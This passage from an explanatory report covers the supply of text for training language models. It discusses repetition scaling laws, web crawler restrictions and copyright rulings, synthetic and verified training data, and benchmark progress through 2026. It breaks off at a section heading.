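| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 6.1 trillion |
| Solar Open | January 2026 | 19.7 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

Qwen3 was almost exactly on Epoch's trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, which would have gone from Llama 3's token count to about 39 trillion by May 2025. It would have passed 110 trillion by August 2026, and none of the 2026 models in the table comes close. But those models come from smaller South Korean developers. The companies with the strongest closed models seldom publish their token counts, so the table can't show whether they have kept to the trend.

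These counts also overstate how much human text the models used. Alibaba used older Qwen models to write trillions of Qwen3's training tokens, and 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's tokens are also synthetic. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus comes from a collection that the chip company NVIDIA publishes, so different developers often train on the same text.

Text is already scarce in many languages and subjects, which a single run-out date for the whole web doesn't show. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* mentions that one web corpus, after filtering, contains only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. Solar Open's developers describe good Korean text as scarce, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* describes high-quality code, mathematics and medical text the same way.

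### What repeated text is worth

A developer who runs short of text can go through it again, though each pass teaches the model less than the one before. Niklas Muennighoff and his co-authors measured this for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. They summed up the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would do as much good:

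D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a constant, fitted at 15.39, that sets how fast repeats lose value. The formula follows from assuming that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it.

For four passes, R is 3. The exponential e^(−3/15.39) is 0.823, so D′ = U × (1 + 15.39 × 0.177) = 3.73U. Four passes therefore count as about 3.7 passes' worth of new text.

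| Passes over the text | Worth in passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

A direct comparison supports the figure for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

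Repeated text starts to do noticeably worse than new text at about four passes, but in the original experiments, further passes brought meaningful gains up to about 16. Some later papers nonetheless treat four passes as the limit of what repetition can do. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a "data wall" at which performance levels off after roughly four passes.

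The 2023 formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition. It assumes that extra passes never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra passes clearly did. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) remeasured the value of repeated text by comparing every repeated run with runs on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. The formula predicts that this would take about 25 passes.

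In about a quarter of the runs where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the repeated model ended up worse than one that had seen the same text only once. They found that the cost of repetition depends on a single ratio:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

Here R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. The extra loss from repeating text, compared with training on the same amount of new text, is nearly proportional to z. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer passes over the same corpus. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. If the corpus grows along with the model, the best number barely changes.

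The order of the repeats matters too. Training on one portion of the data several times in a row before moving on to the next did much more damage than spreading the repeats out.

Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts that, with a fixed corpus, more compute eventually makes a model worse, whether it goes toward a larger model or more passes over the data. For 500 million tokens, that point comes at 164 million parameters and just over five passes. They used one training recipe throughout, so they haven't shown that this ceiling holds for every way of training.

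### Getting more from a fixed corpus

Changing the training recipe can remove that ceiling, at least at small scale. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, models with too many parameters or too many passes over the data overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training text that didn't help with new text.

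The researchers then increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With weight decay tuned, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43.

Training several models and averaging their predictions worked even better. Models that start from different random numbers learn somewhat different patterns from the same text, so their averaged predictions are better than those of any one model. Averaging more and more 300-million-parameter models was predicted to bring the loss down to a limit of 3.34, and further tuning lowered that limit to 3.27. Using larger models, and more of them, gave a result that the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match.

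The gain comes on top of ordinary repetition, because the standard recipe already included the best number of passes over the data. A user wouldn't have to run all the models, because Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

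It is unknown whether a factor of five would hold at the scale of leading models. The main experiment used 1/75,000 as much data as Llama 3, and the predicted limits assume an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage persists with more data, but nobody has published a test with trillions of tokens.

Another option is to change the kind of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage. The diffusion models did better when text was scarce but compute was plentiful.

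### Who may collect the text

The estimates so far count the text that exists, but site owners increasingly refuse to let AI developers use it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the access rules of 14,000 web domains. Site owners can list unwelcome crawlers in a robots.txt file. Between 2023 and 2024, these files put at least 5% of the tokens in C4, the cleaned extract of Common Crawl, completely off limits. Among the most important and most actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

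The gap between 5% and 28% matters more than either figure because it reflects which sites restricted access. They were disproportionately sites that publish new and valuable text, such as news sites. If developers obey those restrictions, their recent web data will lean towards less careful sites, where AI text is also more common.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can block them. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial that lets site owners charge for each page a crawler takes. Neither measure affects text that developers or archives have already saved.

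In 2024, companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality sources of training data, and sometimes paying for them (Fortune, 2024). Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

Licences like these provide high-quality, recent text, but not much of it. A newspaper publishing 200 articles of 800 words every day produces about 73 million tokens a year. A thousand such newspapers would supply 73 billion, or 0.2% of Qwen3's training data.

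American courts gave developers partial support in 2025. In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he said that the plaintiffs had argued their case badly and that training without permission would often be illegal. In February, another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing search tool. These are trial court decisions, which don't bind other judges.

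*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (January 2026) still described copyright as unresolved, even for corpora that anyone can download. The Pile, an older public corpus, went offline after criticism that it included pirated books. Its replacement, the Common Pile, contains only public-domain or openly licensed text. It comes to 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each. That is enough to train a useful model, but only about 2% of the usable text that Epoch's figures imply.

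### Text outside ordinary web pages

Developers can add text that earlier pipelines ignored. PDFs hold many reports, papers and manuals, but their text is harder to extract than a web page's. In September 2025 Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs. Solar Open's developers extracted 0.4 trillion tokens from PDFs with their own software.

Books are a smaller reserve of text than the web. Google counted about 130 million different titles in 2010. At 100,000 words each, they would provide about 16 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the usable text on the indexed web. Most are under copyright or have never been scanned. In 2025, Harvard University's library released a collection of nearly a million scanned volumes that are out of copyright, which contains 242 billion tokens. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, which Judge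 Alsup's ruling allowed.

Speech is more plentiful. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is only about 11 billion tokens. But Epoch's estimate for all video on the web works out to 12.5 billion hours. If someone spoke throughout all of it, the transcripts would contain 140 trillion tokens, more than the usable text on the indexed web. The real figure must be lower, because many videos contain music, silence or copies of other videos. YouTube's rules also restrict copying.

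A model can also learn directly from images and video. Epoch estimates that images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. It considers this too little to prevent a shortage if demand keeps growing at the same pace.

The biggest untapped store of human text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and messaging apps hold about the same. Demand grows so fast that using all of it would delay the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half. They doubt that any developer could use it all, because training on private messages would violate people's privacy and rival companies own different parts of it.

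Chatbot companies have one private source that is easier to use, their customers' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, but adding those words to a corpus would add AI text. The human text is what users type, including corrections that show where an answer went wrong.

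Computer code can also help make up for a shortage of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's ordinary text with Python code and found no loss on language tasks. They suggest doubling a corpus by adding code and then training on it four times, which they expect to work as well as eight times as much text. Their formula gives slightly less, about 7.5 times.

### The "peak data" argument

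In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and predicted that pretraining as developers then practised it would end. He suggested that AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when models answer questions might replace it.

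The best-known reply came from Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he wrote that the improvement over the previous version was as large as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". He credited both better pretraining and better post-training. Vinyals was describing his own company's product, and his claim doesn't contradict Sutskever's point about supply, because a team can improve pretraining without finding more text.

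Sutskever was right that the supply of human text grows much more slowly than compute. But the comparison with fuel is misleading, because developers still have the text after training on it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had made a similar comparison in Fortune that June, likening the search for data to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource.

### What a shortage does to a model

When the supply of text stops growing, the scaling law's data term, B/D^β, stops shrinking but doesn't rise. The table shows the term's size for different supplies of clean text, calculated with the effective-data formula for repeated passes.

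| Supply of text | Data term, 2022 constants | Data term, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion tokens, one pass | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| 100 trillion tokens, one pass | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| 100 trillion tokens, four passes | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 100 trillion tokens, unlimited passes | 0.023 | 0.006 |

Even with an infinite amount of further text, a developer who had used the whole usable web four times could lower the loss by only 0.010 more with the corrected constants, or 0.034 with the original ones. Both figures rest on extrapolation far beyond the experiments, and the last row is too optimistic because very heavy repetition does harm. The law also gives no way to convert such small differences in loss into differences in ability.

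Epoch calculated what would happen if models kept growing while the dataset stayed at 300 trillion tokens. Performance would improve until the total gain matched what about 100 times more compute would bring if used optimally, then level off. New models wouldn't have to be worse than earlier ones, because developers could always train on the old corpus again.

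## Training data made by machines on purpose

A developer who runs short of human text can have a model write more, as Alibaba did for trillions of Qwen3's training tokens. Developers who do this usually bring in information from outside the model and discard bad results. By contrast, the experiments in which models got worse after training on earlier models' output added almost nothing new to the loop.

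### Where new information comes from

The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, appears to rule out any benefit from synthetic data. According to the theorem, processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about its source. If a model's output is only processed training data, a second model trained on that output can learn nothing about the world that wasn't in the original text.

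The theorem doesn't apply if something else enters the process. Four things can:

- A source document supplies facts, and the model only rewrites them.
- A stronger model supplies what it learned from its own, larger training set. This helps developers who are behind, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy.
- A verifier, which is a person, program or model that checks generated data, supplies the knowledge of which outputs are right.
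- An environment, such as a computer that runs code or a search engine, returns a result that the model didn't know in advance.

Synthetic data can also help when it adds no outside information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out the best chess move in every position from the rules alone. No real computer can do this, so real learners benefit from worked examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superhuman player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. By the classical measures of information, its self-play games contained hardly anything beyond the rules.

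Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. Computation can increase epiplexity, which is why generated data can teach a model something. The researchers caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

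### Rewriting human text

The most common way to make synthetic text for pretraining is to rephrase existing text. A developer gives a model a web page and prompts it to rewrite the content, for example as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. Textbook-style data relies much more on the model, which receives only a topic or outline and writes a chapter from what it learned in training.

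*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rephrased web text with textbook-style synthetic text by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text on its own was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%.

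The web text in this comparison was unfiltered Common Crawl, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning the text. A developer with a well-curated corpus should expect a smaller gain. The researchers also extrapolated to 8 trillion tokens from curves fitted to runs of at most 100 billion, and they tested only one generation of synthetic data.

Even so, the results count against the most pessimistic reading of *Strong Model Collapse*, that any fixed share of machine data eventually stops a model from improving. In the fitted scaling laws, every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower estimated limit on loss than web text alone. Kang and colleagues say the textbook mixtures follow the pattern that collapse theory predicts, but their own curves are more favourable than that pattern. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens,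 while a mixture with two thirds did worse than web text alone.

NVIDIA has used rephrasing on a much larger scale. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote the worst pages in Wikipedia's style to remove noise and errors. It rewrote the best pages in five ways, including summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, which turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion.

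An 8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on the best part of this corpus scored 59.0% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 53.4% when the same model was trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus. Su and colleagues also improved how they selected web pages, so rephrasing doesn't account for the whole gain. In a longer run of 15 trillion tokens, their model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 points on average across ten tests.

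In April 2026, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared rephrasing methods against a baseline of filtered web text in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores from 12 tests. Training on DCLM gave an average of 13.8. Training on only the high-quality part of FineWeb, which they mixed with the rewritten text in other runs, gave 11.8.

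| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Most of the older prompts the researchers tried, such as rewriting in the style of Wikipedia, did no better than DCLM. Rewriting can also make poor pages useful. Low-quality web text scored 8.8 by itself, but when it was rewritten as tutorials and mixed with high-quality text, the mix scored 13.0, higher than the high-quality text alone.

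The rewriting model's size matters little. When the researchers trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model, text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model worked about as well as text from a 27-billion-parameter one (16.9 and 16.7). Kang and colleagues also found no benefit from rewriting models larger than 8 billion parameters. If the gains came mainly from the rewriting model's own knowledge, a larger one should have helped. The source documents probably supply most of the facts, and rewriting makes them easier to learn.

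Small rewriting models also make the method cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours, which would cost about $29,000 at $2 an hour. Paying people to write that much would cost about $17 billion at the rate assumed earlier, though their text would also contain new facts and ideas, which rewriting can't supply.

For a developer who has run out of new text, training on synthetic text should be compared with repeating the same text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* describes SynPro, a method in which a small model repeatedly rewrites the corpus. Reinforcement learning rewards the rewriting model for clear prose, faithfulness to the source, and coverage of material that the model in training hasn't yet learned. SynPro got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much value from the text as repetition did, measured by how much new text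 would give the same test scores. Models of 1.1 and 2 billion parameters trained this way also did better than models trained on an equivalent amount of new text.

The largest SynPro run used only 4 billion tokens of human text, about one nine-thousandth of Qwen3's training set. The rewriting model had also been trained on far more text than the model trained on its rewrites, so the rewrites may have included some outside knowledge despite the faithfulness check. Still, the result suggests that current training leaves much of the value in existing text unused.

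### Generating, checking and keeping

For questions with right answers, a developer can have a model generate many answers and keep only those that pass a check. This works because a model can often produce a right answer among many attempts without being able to identify which one is right.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small model that calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%.

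The researchers then trained new models on the first one's answers. A new model trained on unchecked answers did worse than the first, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first had trained on. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 300 right, so its error rate p is 70%. A checker keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones, and the next model trains on what remains.

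| Checker | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% | 50% |
| Weak (φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.5) | 270 | 350 | 44% | 64% |
| Good (φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.1) | 270 | 70 | 79% | 90% |
| Perfect (φ = 1, ψ = 0) | 300 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The breakdown point is the highest error rate at which right answers still outnumber wrong ones after checking. That requires (1 − p) × φ to be larger than p × ψ, which gives

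p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that in a simple classification task with unlimited data, a model trained on the remaining answers becomes perfectly accurate if the error rate is below this point and perfectly wrong if it is above. In the example, the good checker can handle a 70% error rate, but the weak one can't. If training on the checked answers raised the model's accuracy to 50%, the good checker would keep 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones in the next round, raising the share of right answers in the training data from 79% to 90%.

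More attempts also make a right answer more likely. If the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one right solution in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. But if the model has no chance of solving the problem, further attempts add nothing. Easy problems produce more right answers, so over many rounds they can fill up the kept data unless the developer limits how many answers to keep for each problem.

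### When the checker is wrong

Checkers don't have to be perfect. In the eigenvalue experiment, the first model was wrong about 80% of the time. According to the formula, a checker that keeps every right answer could let through at most a quarter of the wrong ones. In practice, the new model beat the first even when the checker let through about half of them. Real tasks may allow more mistakes because their wrong answers vary and don't all push the model in the same direction.

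A stronger model isn't always better at selecting training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news articles, then used Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, to choose which of Llama-2's summaries to keep. Llama-3's choices were about as useful as a random selection, while Llama-2's own choices produced a better model. The best results came from keeping the summaries closest to human-written ones. Training on the closest eighth produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. However, this method only works for developers who already have human summaries.

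Repeated checking is also limited by the verifier's knowledge. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that generates data, has it filtered by a verifier and retrains on the result, over many rounds. They proved that, in linear regression, the model moves towards what they call the verifier's knowledge center, the parameter values that the verifier treats as correct, and eventually reaches it if the amount of checked data keeps growing.

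Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 14, and the verifier's is 9. If each round halves the distance between the two estimates by moving the model's, it goes to 11.5, 10.25, 9.63 and 9.31, and approaches 9. The model's error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A developer who saw only the first two rounds would expect the improvement to continue.

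Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that draws handwritten digits. The model started with only 500 real images and was retrained 40 times on its own output, while a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the images for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The model finally scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped earlier or reversed, and without a verifier the images deteriorated badly.

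The verifier in this experiment had learned from 120 times as many real images as the model had. Its checks passed some of that knowledge on to the model but couldn't provide knowledge the verifier lacked. This limit matters much less in areas such as arithmetic and formal proof, where a program can establish whether an answer is right.

### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's work during training by scoring each attempt at a task. A method called GRPO, which DeepSeek uses, compares each score with the average for the same task. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get a value of +0.75 and the failed ones −0.25, so training makes the steps that led to success more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value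 is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Web text usually gives finished solutions and rarely includes the false starts before them, and it can't show which mistakes a particular new model will make. Step-by-step records of someone using software are rarer still. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) calls such data inherently scarce, unlike ordinary pretraining text, and describes using generated tasks instead.

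Machine-made training tasks don't need to contain true facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used simple rules to generate fictional worlds and questions that require combining several facts about them. A program could check every answer because it had created the world. Models trained on these questions got better at answering real questions of the same kind. The training data contained no useful facts about the real world, so the skill of combining facts must have carried over.

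Developers can also use machines to generate the programs that check answers. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used a system that produced puzzles and reasoning tasks together with these checkers. For many tasks, such as making a timetable with dozens of constraints, writing a program to check a solution is easier than finding a solution. Training on the generated tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BBEH, a difficult reasoning test, by 27% of its starting score. Both the automatic checks and the variety of tasks contributed to the gain.

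Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning worked better on models that already had strong relevant knowledge. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no useful signal, and a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information no matter how long the attempt was. A shortage of good pretraining text could therefore also slow progress in post-training.

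### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open models have published the most detail. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it used more than 10% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining. It generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tasks that require tools. It also trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, and used their output to train the final model. That model came close to the specialists' performance, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. The specialists' output improved the final model because training on tasks with checked results had first improved the specialists.

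*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 30,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tasks. The coding and search tasks ran in real environments, and the general tasks in generated ones. Xiaomi found that training on coding tasks also improved scores in mathematics and general reasoning.

Synthetic data is also part of pretraining. *A.X K2 Technical Report* says the developers generated new text with stronger open models as well as their own, and greatly increased the share of software engineering data and tool-use records. *Motif 3* mentions synthetic examples but doesn't state their share of the corpus.

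These reports show that synthetic data is standard practice, but not how much of each model's ability comes from it. Companies rarely publish a comparison with the same model trained without it. The developers of the strongest closed models seldom disclose as much as these reports do.

### Loss of variety

Good synthetic data can still be repetitive. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 115 of the 1,000 outputs they examined began with the same text. SmolLM2, a model from Hugging Face, gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's output did better than those trained on Qwen 3's. The researchers attribute this to SmolLM2's greater variety, although the outputs differed in other ways too.

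Checking can also reduce variety. In the digit experiment, the verifier rejected hard-to-draw digits more often, so the researchers had to select images separately for each digit to keep the easy ones from dominating.

Mixing in web text restores much of what synthetic text lacks. In the comparison of rewriting formats, mixtures beat purely synthetic data every time, mainly by improving scores on common-sense and language tests. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, but the best mixtures still produced a lower loss.

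Apart from the digit experiment, these results come from one generation of synthetic data. Su and colleagues hope for a cycle in which better models make better data, which trains better models. But each round could remove more rare words and styles, as in the experiments on model collapse. Nobody appears to have tested this over many generations at the scale of a leading model. Developers can limit the risk by rewriting the original human pages each time instead of the previous model's versions.

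### Subjects without checkable answers

A program can't decide whether an essay is insightful or a historical judgement is fair. For general tasks, DeepSeek uses a model to grade answers against a list of criteria written for each prompt. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for research reports. A judge scores each report on several criteria, and the scores become training rewards.

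Criteria make grading more consistent but don't add to the judge's knowledge. Yi and colleagues' result suggests that such training will move a model towards the judge's standards, including its mistakes and preferences. Xiaomi found that skills carry over from coding, which offers some hope for other subjects, but the tests it reports also have checkable answers. This objection to synthetic data has the weakest answer so far. Progress could continue in mathematics and programming but slow in subjects that depend on judgement or new facts about the world.

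### Leaked test questions

Synthetic data could raise test scores without making a model more capable. The model that writes the data may reproduce test questions it has memorised, or the pages it rewrites may contain them. Niklaus and colleagues searched for word sequences from the tests and found them in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original web text. This suggests that rewriting did not add exact copies, but the search would miss reworded questions.

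The experiment with fictional worlds is stronger evidence, because its invented facts can't reveal the answers to real questions, so leaks can't explain the gains. The training could still have made the models more familiar with the type of question.

Rephrasing may raise scores partly because it makes a model familiar with a test's format. When the researchers rewrote pages as tables followed by a question and answer, scores rose by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. A model's results on a single test can therefore exaggerate what synthetic data has added. Tests in unfamiliar formats, with questions written after the training data was collected, measure this better.

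## Whether capability has stopped rising

AI capability has not stopped rising. From August 2025 to late 2026, the best models improved about as fast as they had over the previous year, while AI text grew from about 16% of web pages to about 24%. One important measure, OpenAI's pretraining loss, hardly moved between early 2023 and late 2025, then fell sharply in 2026. The cause of that stall is more relevant to whether degraded data limits capability than any single test score.

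### Four measures of capability

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models released years apart even after the older tests have become too easy. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. With D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 150 scores 50% and a model at 160 scores 73%. Going from 170 to 180 adds only 7 points, from 88% to 95%, so strong models' scores differ little on an easy test.

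In Epoch AI's table, the first GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Another edition of the index gives it 167. Either score is a gain of about 15 points a year since GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page shows a best score of 173 later in 2026. Individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so a jump of a few points in a few months doesn't prove that progress has sped up again.

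METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the length doubled about every four months. A later correction to METR's method lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's results therefore rule out a ceiling before early 2026 but don't show whether capability kept rising after that. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for much real work.

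FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, and all the scores below are for the corrected version. They come from the *GPT-5.2* page, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Released | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 20% |
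| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% (OpenAI's figure) |

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so OpenAI's own scores on it warrant some caution. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has no such arrangement, and its models' scores rose from 5% with Opus 4.5 to 88% in about seven months.

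ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can play unfamiliar games without instructions, working out the rules and the goal for itself. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the organisers use to connect every model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a different set-up, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports. That set-up used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers, so only the 62.7% score can be compared fairly with other models' scores.

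Better test scores don't mean that models can do a person's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Progress is also uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many users find GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at hard problems but poor at working out what they want.

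### Rising scores and rising AI text

The following table shows the best ECI score and the share of web pages with AI text at each date. The shares for the first three dates are calculated from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues measured.

| Date | Pages with AI text | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 2% | 126 |
| December 2024 | About 10% | 143 |
| August 2025 | About 16% | 150 |
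| August to September 2026 | About 24% | 166 |

Rising scores show that models haven't yet reached a ceiling, but not that AI text is harmless, because nobody knows what the same models would have scored with cleaner data. If AI text had lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on the index by one point, the drop would be too small to detect.

The web's present condition has also had little time to affect models. A model released in September 2026 finished most of its pretraining months earlier, on a corpus that probably included many years of older text. Any harm from pages published in 2026 would appear mainly in models from 2027 onwards.

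Degraded data could instead be making progress more expensive. Models of a given ability are getting cheaper to use, but that reveals little about the cost of training them. For example, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol, from November 2026, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Spending on pretraining compute has grown so fast that developers could be spending substantially more because of poor data without any sign of it in the scores.

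### The stall in pretraining

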